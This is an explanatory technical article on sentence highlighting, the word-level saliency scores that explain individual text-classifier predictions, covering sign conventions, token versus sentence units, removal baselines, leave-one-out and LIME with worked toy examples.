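# Sentence Highlighting: Word-Level Saliency Explanations for Text Classifiers

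## What sentence highlighting is and how to read its signs

Sentence highlighting explains one prediction of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as spam and not spam. The explanation gives each word of the text a signed number. A positive number means the word pushed the classifier towards the category in question, a negative number means it pushed the classifier away, and a number near zero means it made little difference. Software usually displays the numbers as colours behind the words. Despite the name, it normally colours individual words or fragments of words, not whole sentences.

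Developers use such highlights mainly to check whether a model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. In *FrenchNews-7* (2026), a benchmark for sorting French news articles by editorial desk, researchers scored the tokens (the words and word fragments a language model splits its input into) of 199 articles to see whether their classifier relied on the vocabulary of each topic or on traces of the publisher.

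### From a text to a number, and from the number to its words

A text classifier first computes a logit for each class, which is a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is e^(S_c) divided by the sum of e^S over all the classes, where S_c is the logit of class c. *Black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for the Python library ELI5, uses a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into four classes. For one post, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.414 for Christianity, 0.376 for medicine, 0.145 for computer graphics and 0.065 for atheism, so it predicts Christianity.

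With only two classes, one logit z is enough. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives 50 per cent and a logit of 3 gives about 95 per cent. A highlight always explains one number, the target score, which is the logit or the probability of one chosen class.

The explanation is local, meaning that it concerns a single text, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. It is also post hoc, meaning that it is computed from a finished model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) contrasts this with intrinsic methods, where engineers design the model to be readable from the start. Because a post-hoc method leaves the classifier unchanged, it cannot make the classifier less accurate, but its explanation is not guaranteed to match what the classifier computes.

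A word's effect in one sentence (local) can have the opposite sign from its average effect across many sentences (global). Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from sentences of film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For one of their networks, the word "best" averaged 4.9 over all the test sentences that contained it, so the network did worse on average without it. But the word scored −0.80 in a sentence that begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and goes on to recommend low expectations, which means the network did better on that sentence without it.

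Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) define sentence highlighting formally in *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*. For a classifier b that gives a text x the prediction y = b(x), a sentence highlighting is a vector s with one entry for each word of x. The entry s_i is positive if word i contributed towards y and negative if it contributed against y. They also write that a greater value means a more important word, but this holds only for absolute values, since a word at −4 matters more than a word at +1.

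The name comes from this survey too. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) used it in the preprint, with "the movie is not that bad" as the example, and the published version once uses "saliency highlighting" instead. Other sources use different terms. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call these input saliency methods. The software library *Interpreto* (2025) lists them under attribution, *QUACKIE* (2020) uses the term heatmap, and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats importance, saliency and attribution as synonyms. Anyone who searches only for "sentence highlighting" will miss most of the literature.

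### Origins

The term "saliency" comes from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how strongly an image classifier's score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel, and drew the result as a map. They kept only the magnitude of this derivative and dropped its sign. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead covered parts of an image and observed how the output changed. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) brought saliency maps to words and sentences. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the derivative to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, and again used absolute values. Explaining a classification by removing words is an older approach. In *Explaining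 Documents' Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2011) looked for a minimal set of words whose removal changes a document's class, so their explanations list words without scoring them. In February 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME gave words signed weights for any classifier and coloured each word by the class it supported. Li and colleagues published their erasure scores, which are also signed, that December.

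### Two senses of "black box"

The title of the survey by Bodria and colleagues can mislead, because the literature uses "black box" in two senses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) covers both senses by defining a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but beyond human understanding.

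The term "black box" causes confusion when papers use it to classify methods, because it has two senses. *QUACKIE* and *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) call a method black-box if it needs no access to the model's internals. Methods that use gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, therefore count as white-box. Yet Bodria and colleagues list integrated gradients, which needs those derivatives, among the methods for explaining black boxes. They follow an earlier survey by the same group, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), in which a black box is a function whose reasoning humans cannot understand. Madsen and colleagues use both senses within a few pages. They call large language networks black boxes because of their complexity, then label a column of their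 overview "black-box" for methods that only evaluate the model.

It is clearer to use "black box" for any model whose workings a person cannot read, and "query-only" for a black box that also exposes only its inputs and outputs. A large neural network with downloadable weights is a black box but not query-only, because anyone who has the weights can compute gradients. If the same network sits behind a company's web interface, it is query-only for outsiders, who can only change the text and observe the output.

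### What the sign refers to

A sign has no meaning until one knows which class the score is about. In a two-class problem the probability of "negative" is one minus the probability of "positive", so whatever raises one lowers the other by exactly the same amount. If a highlight of the positive class gives "fun" +2 on the logit, the highlight of the negative class gives it −2. The text, the model and the method are all unchanged. (Where a model computes a separate logit for each class, this mirror image holds for the probabilities and for the difference between the two logits. It need not hold for each logit alone, since a word can raise both.)

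With more than two classes, no class has a single opposite, and each word has one score per class. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, say that when a model recognises a strong pattern for one class, the words in that pattern should have highly positive scores for that class and highly negative scores for the others.

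The explained class is often the predicted one, but it can also be the correct one. In an invented example from Madsen and colleagues, a model gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 of being negative, though negative is the correct label. A developer could ask what pushed the model towards "positive", its prediction, or towards "negative". The two highlights contain the same numbers with opposite signs, so readers need a legend to know which class is being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their displays by giving each class its own colour, with green for words that support "Christianity" and magenta for words that support "Atheism".

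Rudin objects to the habit of showing an explanation only for the correct class. The two saliency maps she prints of one photograph, for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map would take it as evidence that the classifier had found the dog. Unsigned scores are especially open to this misreading because they show that a part of the input mattered but not in which direction. The token scores in *FrenchNews-7* are unsigned because each is a sum of absolute values.

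The sign also depends on a comparison. A word raised the score if the score is higher than it would have been without the word, and somebody has to decide what "without" means, such as leaving a gap or inserting a placeholder or another word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include this choice in their notation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In their account, most additive methods divide up the difference f(x) − f(x'), where f is the logit of one class, x is the actual input and x' is a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Changing x' can change the scores, including their signs. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

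Finally, the sign does not show whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. Li and colleagues measured every score against the correct label, and their most negative scores include −0.80 for "best" in an unfavourable review and −0.84 for "shame" in a favourable one. Both scores are negative because "best" pulled the network towards the favourable label and "shame" pulled it towards the unfavourable one, which was the wrong label in each case.

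### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Context can turn a word round as well. In one example from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), the phrase "never boring" supports a positive prediction, although "boring" alone would hardly do so. An invented classifier with the same habit makes the difficulty exact. It judges the text "not bad, fun", and its logit for the class "positive" is

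z = −1·not − 3·bad + 5·(not and bad together) + 2·fun,

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and as 0 if it is absent. The term with the 5 applies only when "not" and "bad" are both there. Three words give eight possible subsets, and the table lists the classifier's output for every one of them.

| Words present | Logit for "positive" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
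| not | −1 | 0.27 |
| bad | −3 | 0.05 |
| fun | 2 | 0.88 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.73 |
| not, fun | 1 | 0.73 |
| bad, fun | −1 | 0.27 |
| not, bad, fun | 3 | 0.95 |

Adding "fun" raises the logit by 2 whatever else is in the text, so any sensible method should give it a score of +2 on the logit scale.

Without "not", adding "bad" counts against the positive class, lowering the logit by 3 (from 0 to −3 in an empty text, and from 2 to −1 when added to "fun"). With "not" present, it counts for the positive class, raising the logit by 2 (from −1 to 1 when added to "not" alone, and from 1 to 3 when added to "not" and "fun"). The difference of 5 between these effects is an interaction, which belongs to "not" and "bad" as a pair. A single score for "bad" has to include all, some or none of that 5. Better access to the model would not help in choosing how much to include, since the table already contains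 everything there is to know about the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. If this held for every word, the question would not arise, but it holds for "fun" and not for "bad." They treat a heat map as a claim, possibly false, about which parts of the input mattered to the model's decision. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction and plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and it can be one without being the other.

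Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights contain no information about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Atanasova and colleagues do compare scores with the words that human annotators marked, but they accept that agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain the prediction.

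In the opposite case, which is more useful in practice, an explanation looks absurd but is informative. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. Among the words with the most weight were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data explained the weight on "Posting", which occurred in 22 per cent of the examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. A method designed to highlight reasonable-looking words would have hidden this fault.

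*UkrMeme* (2026), a study of persuasion in Ukrainian memes, suggests how strong that preference can be. It compares the words that a vision-language model gave as its reasons with the words picked out by relevance propagation, a method that traces the output back through the network. About a third of the words the model gave were emotional, compared with 12.7 per cent of the words that only propagation selected, more of which were function words and punctuation. The stated reasons lean towards what a reader would expect of a persuasive meme. This is only a ground for suspicion, because a comma with a high score may be a real cue or an artefact of the method, and the comparison does not show which.

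Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, and propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and given inputs. The small classifier shows that faithfulness also depends on which question the explanation is meant to answer. A score of +2 for "bad" correctly describes the effect of deleting the word from "not bad, fun", but is wrong about the word's effect on its own.

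## Choosing the units, the class and the meaning of absence

Any scoring method requires first choosing which pieces of text to score, which of the classifier's outputs to explain, and how to treat a piece as absent. These choices are usually left to software defaults, and readers of the finished highlight rarely see them.

### Word fragments, words and phrases

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a rare word is split into several of them. In an example from *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), "Himalayas" becomes "Himal" and "ayas". A score for "ayas" means little to a reader, and removing half a word can change the meaning of the other half. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that classify records written out as text, uses the example "Age: 50". Removing the token "5" leaves "Age: 0", and the model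 responds as if the record described a newborn. TabSHAP therefore removes the whole entry, including the word "Age".

The same remedy, removing all the tokens together, works for words. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) similarly learns one mask value shared by all the tokens of a word. Another option is to score each token and combine the scores afterwards. If a word's two tokens score +3 and −1, the word scores +2 by their sum, +1 by their mean and +3 by their maximum.

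Summing token scores suits methods whose scores add up to the total change in the target score, because the sum preserves that total, but it tends to favour words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. The mean removes this bias but doesn't preserve the total. Taking the largest value ignores evidence against the class. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses the mean and leaves out punctuation. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compares the largest value with the sum for groups of tokens longer than a word and reports the same overall trend for both, though this is weaker evidence about any single highlight than about averages over many texts. Token scores can also be worth keeping, because a high score on one fragment may show what triggered the model's memory of the whole word, as *DePass*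 (2025) suggests in an example that splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia".

Explanation methods differ in how they treat repeated words. When LIME is applied to a classifier that only counts words, it switches all occurrences of a word on or off together, as *A hybrid transformer and attention based recurrent neural network* (2024) explains. Other methods score each occurrence separately, which can hide a word's effect. The small classifier from the previous section registers only whether a word is present, so in "not bad, fun, fun", deleting either "fun" changes nothing and each occurrence scores 0. Deleting both lowers the logit by 2, but a highlight based on the separate scores would leave "fun" uncoloured.

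Units can also be larger than words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* includes a negative film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive", where "positive" on its own would mislead. If "not bad" is one unit in "not bad, fun", removing it lowers the logit from 3 to 2, so the phrase scores +1. With "fun" at +2, the scores add up to 3, leaving no interaction to divide between them. The +1 shows that the classifier treats "not bad" as mild praise, but it hides the opposing effects of −1, −3 and +5 that add up to it.

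The phrase score cannot be calculated from the word scores either. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, scores a word by the change in the target score when that word alone is removed. It gives "not" +4 and "bad" +2. Their sum is 6, their mean is 3 and their maximum is 4, but the phrase score is 1. The sum is 5 too high because it counts the interaction between the words twice, once in each word's score.

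*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) describes a compromise that keeps one score per word. The method deletes each N-word phrase containing the word, one at a time, and averages how much the deletions lower the logit. With N = 2 and the comma ignored, deleting "not bad" lowers the logit by 1 and deleting "bad, fun" lowers it by 4, so "bad" scores 2.5. Someone still has to choose N without knowing which words belong together.

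### Whole sentences and longer segments

In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues argue for removing whole sentences. They removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then compared how BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, represents the original and altered texts. The distance between the two sets of representations was 8.6 for missing words and 4.1 for missing sentences. They also trained a classifier to detect the alterations. It detected five missing words far more easily than one missing sentence, for which its accuracy was mostly close to chance. Missing sentences remained detectable, however, with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

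Larger units also leave fewer subsets to explore. The passages in their example average 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences, which gives about 2.8 × 10^41 possible subsets of words but only about 34 of sentences. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) shows how the number of candidate subsets limits any method that queries a model with parts of the input masked. Identifying the k features that matter among d takes log₂(d choose k) bits of information, which is about 28.5 bits for five words out of 138 and 2.3 bits for one sentence out of five. Under the paper's noise model, each query supplies a limited amount of information, and if the task needs more bits per query than that, the probability of error tends to one whatever the method.

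Rychener and colleagues tested their sentence method on QUACKIE, where classifiers judge whether a passage answers a question. The correct explanation is the sentence that contains the answer, and the scores below measure overlap with that sentence, out of 100.

| Method | Altered texts per explanation | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
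| LIME on words, summed by sentence | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME on words, summed by sentence | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

The gap is large, but the benchmark favors sentences. It never requires a word as the answer, and ten queries are enough to remove each of five sentences in turn, but not each of 138 words. Rychener and colleagues themselves think words may be the better unit for short texts such as tweets. For the one-sentence text "not bad, fun", a sentence-level explanation would be a single number, +3.

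Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, tested whether sentence scores are more stable than token scores. They used film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, with four classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. They scored tokens and sentences with a Shapley-value method, which averages a unit's effect over many sets of other units. They trained each classifier twice from different random starting weights and compared the highest-scoring quarter of the units. For BERT on film reviews, the two sets of sentences were identical in 53 per cent of cases, and the two sets of tokens never were. Sentences agreed better in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, and tokens agreed better in the other four, all on Wikipedia. Sentences have an advantage partly because a text contains fewer of them. The top quarter of eight sentences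 is two sentences, and two models can easily pick the same two, whereas dozens of tokens almost never match exactly.

Zafar and colleagues ran the method ten times on the same classifier and text. When they removed whole sentences, the results were more consistent than for tokens in all 12 combinations. When they summed token scores into sentence scores, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over sentences. Such grouping simplifies the display but does not make the alterations more natural.

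Zafar and colleagues also claim that sentence highlights are significantly better for people than token highlights, but their tests do not support this. Participants labelled film reviews correctly 87 per cent of the time without highlights, 80 per cent with token highlights and 84 per cent with sentence highlights. On Wikipedia articles the figures were 62, 61 and 65 per cent. The comparisons of token with sentence highlights gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.10, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons.

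The best unit also depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that, in conversations with a Llama model, scores based on average attention worked better with sentences, since single function words and punctuation marks can receive large spikes of attention. The AttnTrace method worked better with words, but it took too much computation to be practical at scale.

A segment need not follow sentence boundaries. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) trains a second neural network to find the segments. This network produces a mask that gives each token a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the token's embedding before classification. Training rewards masks that preserve the right answer, leave the classifier uncertain when it receives only the rejected part, cover a moderate share of the text and change little between neighbouring tokens. The last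 condition produces continuous stretches, 3.35 per sequence on average.

Berman and colleagues tested the network on DNA sequences, not text. The classifier identified the phylum (a broad biological group) with 97.4 per cent balanced accuracy on full sequences, 95.5 per cent on masked ones and 28.2 per cent when they inverted the masks. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 cut the accuracy on masked sequences to 52.6 per cent, so the faintly masked tokens still carried much of the information the classifier needed. The average mask value was 0.73, so the masks were not very selective. They also have no negative values, so they cannot show which segments are evidence against a class. The method's clear advantage is speed. After nearly 16 hours of training, the network masked 103,638 sequences in twenty minutes, while LIME took 26 seconds for each sequence and taxonomic rank.

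### Which class, and which scale

The next choice is the target score, which can be the logit or the probability. Removing "not" from "not bad, fun" lowers the logit for "positive" from 3 to −1, a drop of 4, and the probability from 0.953 to 0.269, a drop of 0.684. The same drop in the logit would have lowered the probability by only 0.018 if the logit had started at 8.

Words also interact on the probability scale in ways they do not on the logit scale. "Fun" always adds 2 to the logit, but it adds anywhere from 0.22 to 0.46 to the probability, depending on which other words are present. The logit is therefore the better target for describing how the classifier combines evidence, and the probability is better for judging whether a word made a practical difference.

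When a probability is already close to 1, more evidence hardly moves it. This saturation can hide important words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studied models that return class probabilities in a single pass, using planted rules with known answers. When either of two triggers was enough for the decision, Shapley-type scores recovered 89.3 to 100 per cent of the pairwise interactions on the logit scale, compared with 57.1 to 82.1 per cent on the probability scale. When the rule required both triggers, the two scales performed about equally well.

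*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the log-odds, log₂(p/(1 − p)). With two classes this is the logit divided by ln 2, so the drop of 4 becomes 5.77. Readers can compare numbers from two tools only if they know which scale each tool uses.

With several classes, a word's differences in probability sum to zero over all the classes, because the probabilities add up to one. Harbecke and Alt (2020) make this a requirement in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They point out that it conflicts with another common requirement, that the scores of all the words add up to the prediction. The scores for every word and class would have to sum to 0 under the first requirement and to 1 under the second. The conflict disappears if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction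 and a baseline, because those differences also sum to zero over the classes.

The class must stay fixed while the text changes. Without "not", the small classifier predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.731. The probability of the original class therefore falls from 0.953 to 0.269, which gives "not" a score of 0.684. If a program used the probability of the top class each time, it would subtract 0.731 from 0.953 and give "not" a score of only 0.222. Some researchers explain the loss instead, which measures the model's error on the correct label. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares this with explaining the score of the top class. The loss falls when the evidence for the correct label grows, so the signs are reversed, and it can't be computed for a new text whose label is unknown.

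### What replaces a missing word

The remaining choice is what "absent" means in practice. The table shows the usual removal rules, applied to "bad" in "not bad, fun".

| Removal rule | What the classifier receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not, fun", with later words moved forward | Can break grammar and join words that were apart |
| Blank | A vector of zeros in the word's position | No real word has this vector |
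| Mask token | The symbol that models such as BERT learn to fill in | Unfamiliar to many finished classifiers |
| Unknown token | The symbol for anything outside the vocabulary | Rare in ordinary text |
| Padding token | The symbol that fills short texts up to a common length | Normally stands outside the text |
| Attention mask | The word, but hidden from the other words | Needs access to the model's internals |
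| Substitute | A likely word, such as "great" | Brings in evidence of its own |

Researchers disagree about the mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token, arguing that this cancels the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Delaunay objects that the token is absent from the pre-training of models that generate text from left to right, and tests deletion alongside it. Kim and colleagues reject it even for BERT, because it does not appear during fine-tuning. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) prefers the unknown token, because a model trained to fill in masks may guess the missing word, and because deletion disturbs the attention between the remaining words more than replacement does.

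The worry behind all these arguments is that broken text may change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing word. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It rates "It 's a masterpiece." as positive, but removing almost any word changes the label to negative, so nearly every word seems to support "positive". The effect can be smaller and harder to notice. Suppose the small classifier also lowered its logit by 1 for any unfamiliar symbol. Replacing words with such a symbol would raise every score by 1, so "fun" would get +3, and even the comma, which has no effect on the classifier's output, would get +1. Kim and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a probability of 0.979, which fell to 0.890 when a padding token replaced the second comma.

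Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that these are still true facts about the classifier, which did respond to the altered text in that way. They object because people expect a highlight to show what the model learned from its data. If BERT learns to classify single words and a mask token then replaces the word, every score depends on the output for a lone mask token. The data taught the model nothing about that input, so the output depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights.

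Hase and colleagues compared five removal rules by applying them to a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens and measuring how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost on two datasets. The mask token and the attention mask reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more with blanks than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with the attention mask. Averaging over substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This result is hard to interpret because accuracy also falls when a fluent substitute changes the text's meaning.

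### Substitutes from a language model

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt independently proposed such substitutes in 2020. A language model lists the words that could fill the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by their likelihood:

f(x without word i) = Σ p(w | the other words) · f(x with w in place of word i).

For the second comma in "clearly, great fun", one candidate is "not", which lowers the probability to 0.457 but has a likelihood of only 0.002, so it has little effect on the score. Across 500 explanations, Kim and colleagues report that words human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with substitutes, compared with 0.175 when the word was replaced with zeros. Harbecke and Alt found that scores from substitutes correlate only moderately with scores from deletion: 0.60 when the classifier judges whether one sentence follows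 from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 when it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure is unsurprising, since deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical.

Replacing a word with a language model's suggestions keeps the text natural, but can understate the importance of predictable words. If the language model gives the original word a likelihood q, and the other candidates lead to an average output m, the word's score on the probability scale is (1 − q)(f(x) − m). When the word is easy to guess, q is close to 1, so the score is close to zero however the classifier uses the word. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a near-zero score for "stepping" in "stepping stone", which BERT predicts with a likelihood of 0.979. The score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. Suppose a language model were 98 per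 cent sure of "bad" in "not bad, fun", and the alternatives had no effect on the small classifier. "Bad" would then score 0.004, compared with 0.222 under deletion.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that substitutes beat deletion for single words, and noted that the test Kim and colleagues had used favours substitutes because it replaces words in the same way. Deleting one word from a sentence usually does little harm. With LIME, which removes about half the words at once, substitutes improved results on several tests that involve retraining the classifier, but did not improve agreement with human annotators.

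Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling a gap from a fixed reference, regardless of the rest of the input, and filling it with something the rest makes likely. The two methods give the same values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. A fixed reference shows how the classifier uses the word, while a likely substitute shows what the word adds to the information already in its neighbours.

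A developer who can retrain the classifier can also train it on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but the classifiers became up to 22.9 points more accurate on altered texts, and the differences between the removal rules nearly disappeared. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) mask anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch, whereas ordinary pre-training masks about 12 or 15 per cent. In their tests on 16 datasets, methods that score words by masking them generally became more faithful. However, the resulting highlights explain the retrained classifier, not the one already in use.

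## Removing words and fitting a local linear model

Once a developer has settled on the units, the target score and the removal rule, the simplest way to score the words is leave-one-out, which the previous section used to compare words with phrases. The score of word i in a text x is

s_i = f(x) − f(x without word i),

where f is the target score. The method needs one query for the full text and one more for each word, so a report of 200 words takes 201 queries. It works on query-only classifiers. Because it involves no random sampling, a second run on the same classifier gives the same scores.

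Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, use word removal to explain a classifier for workplace accident reports, part of a planned safety assistant for highway construction. A fixed language model turns each report into an embedding. Small neural networks then predict official codes for the event, the source of the injury, the nature of the injury and the part of the body. To explain a code, the program deletes each word in turn, embeds the shortened report and records how far the probability of the top code drops. All the networks take the same embedding as input, so one pass through the words explains every code.

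Smetana and colleagues show one worked example, an accident involving a gas explosion. The words that mattered for the nature of the injury included "third-degree" and "burns", and those for the part of the body included "face", "arm" and "hand". They describe the scores as exploratory, yet conclude that the networks are actually reading the narrative and do not share a lexical shortcut. The example supports only the claim that they do not share a shortcut. Four networks that highlight different words are not relying on the same cue, but each could still be matching keywords, because the confidence of a program that looked up "burns" in a list would also drop if the word were removed.

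Negative scores can be more informative. Li and colleagues listed the words whose removal most improved a network's prediction of the correct label, which revealed types of sentence that the network misread. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in an unfavourable review that begins "flat, but with a revelatory performance", where the praise is only a concession. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where an insult is used as a compliment. Other words on the list came from ironic or hypothetical remarks, or from descriptions of a film's plot. Developers can turn such a list into test cases for improving the classifier.

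### Words that combine and words that overlap

For "not bad, fun", leave-one-out gives "fun" a score of +2. The previous section gave +4 for "not" and +2 for "bad", so the scores add up to 8. The whole text raises the logit by only 3, because the scores for "not" and "bad" both include the full interaction of 5. Each score correctly describes the effect of deleting one word, but it is a mistake to treat the three scores as shares of the prediction.

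Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. Suppose a second invented classifier has a logit of 4 if a text contains "great" or "superb" or both, and 0 otherwise. For the text "great, superb", removing either word leaves the logit at 4 because the other word remains. Both words score 0, so the highlight is blank even though these two words are the whole reason for the prediction. Reviewers often say the same thing twice, so this problem can easily arise in practice.

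A method has to remove words together to expose the overlap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, alter all subsets of the input features so that their scores account for both interactions and redundancies. The number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so longer texts need a shortcut.

One shortcut is to look for a small group of words that jointly affect the output. FRED, the method in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), makes about 3,000 copies of a text and alters each word in each copy with probability one half. It then searches for the smallest group of words whose joint absence lowers the average output by a chosen share, 15 per cent by default.

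When FRED uses plain masking on "great, superb", the average logit is 3 over all the copies, 2 over the copies without "great", and 0 over the copies without either word. FRED would return both words at a threshold of 50 per cent but only one at the default threshold, because removing one word already lowers the average by a third. FRED also scores individual words by this drop in the average, which gives "great" and "superb" +1 each instead of 0.

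### LIME for text, step by step

LIME also removes many words at once, but it summarises the results with a linear model, which gives each word a fixed number of points and adds them up. This stand-in for the classifier is called a surrogate. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the standard procedure:

1. LIME counts the distinct words in the text, d, and draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely.
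2. It picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.
3. It sends the shortened copy to the classifier and records the output y, together with a list z that has a 1 for each word still present and a 0 for each missing word.
4. It gives the copy a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. After repeating this for n copies, it fits a linear model that predicts y from z.
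6. It reports the largest coefficients of the linear model as the scores of the words.

The weight in step 4 depends on the cosine distance between z and a list of ones, which stands for the full text. This distance is D = 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

π = e^(−D²/(2ν²)),

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth. With ν = 0.25, a copy that has lost half its words counts about half as much as the full text, and a copy that has lost nine tenths of them counts for about 2 per cent. A larger bandwidth makes the weights more equal.

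Step 5 uses weighted ridge regression. It chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β to minimise

Σ π(y − β₀ − β·z)² + λ‖β‖²,

where the sum runs over all the copies. The first part is the weighted squared error. The second part discourages large coefficients, and with the default λ = 1 it has little effect when there are thousands of copies.

According to its documentation, the lime package, the original software, defaults to 5,000 samples, a bandwidth of 25 and at most 10 words in the explanation. This bandwidth corresponds to ν = 0.25, because the code multiplies the distance by 100. The package can also treat each position in the text as a separate unit, which its documentation recommends only for classifiers that use word order. Nearly all modern neural classifiers use word order, so the default of not separating positions may be the wrong choice for them.

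Other packages use the name LIME for somewhat different calculations. Interpreto makes 100 altered copies by default and explains the logit, while the original package expects probabilities. ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight unless the user sets a bandwidth. According to its *LIME* page, ELI5 also fits a classifier to the outputs, whereas the original package fits a regression. A highlight labelled "LIME" is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce without the name of the package and its settings.

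### The small classifier under LIME

The calculation is easiest to follow if each of the eight subsets of "not bad, fun" appears once with equal weight. Each word's coefficient is then the average logit of the four subsets that contain it minus the average logit of the four that do not. The subsets with "bad" have logits of −3, 1, −1 and 3, which average 0. Those without it have logits of 0, −1, 2 and 1, which average 0.5, so the coefficient for "bad" is −0.5. The same calculation gives +1.5 for "not" and +2 for "fun", and the intercept is −1.25.

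LIME and leave-one-out now disagree about the sign of "bad". Leave-one-out gives it +2, because deleting it from this text removes a compliment. LIME gives it −0.5, because it averages over texts with and without "not", and "bad" lowers the score slightly more when "not" is absent than it raises it when "not" is present. On the probability scale, the LIME scores keep the same signs, at +0.25 for "not", −0.10 for "bad" and +0.32 for "fun".

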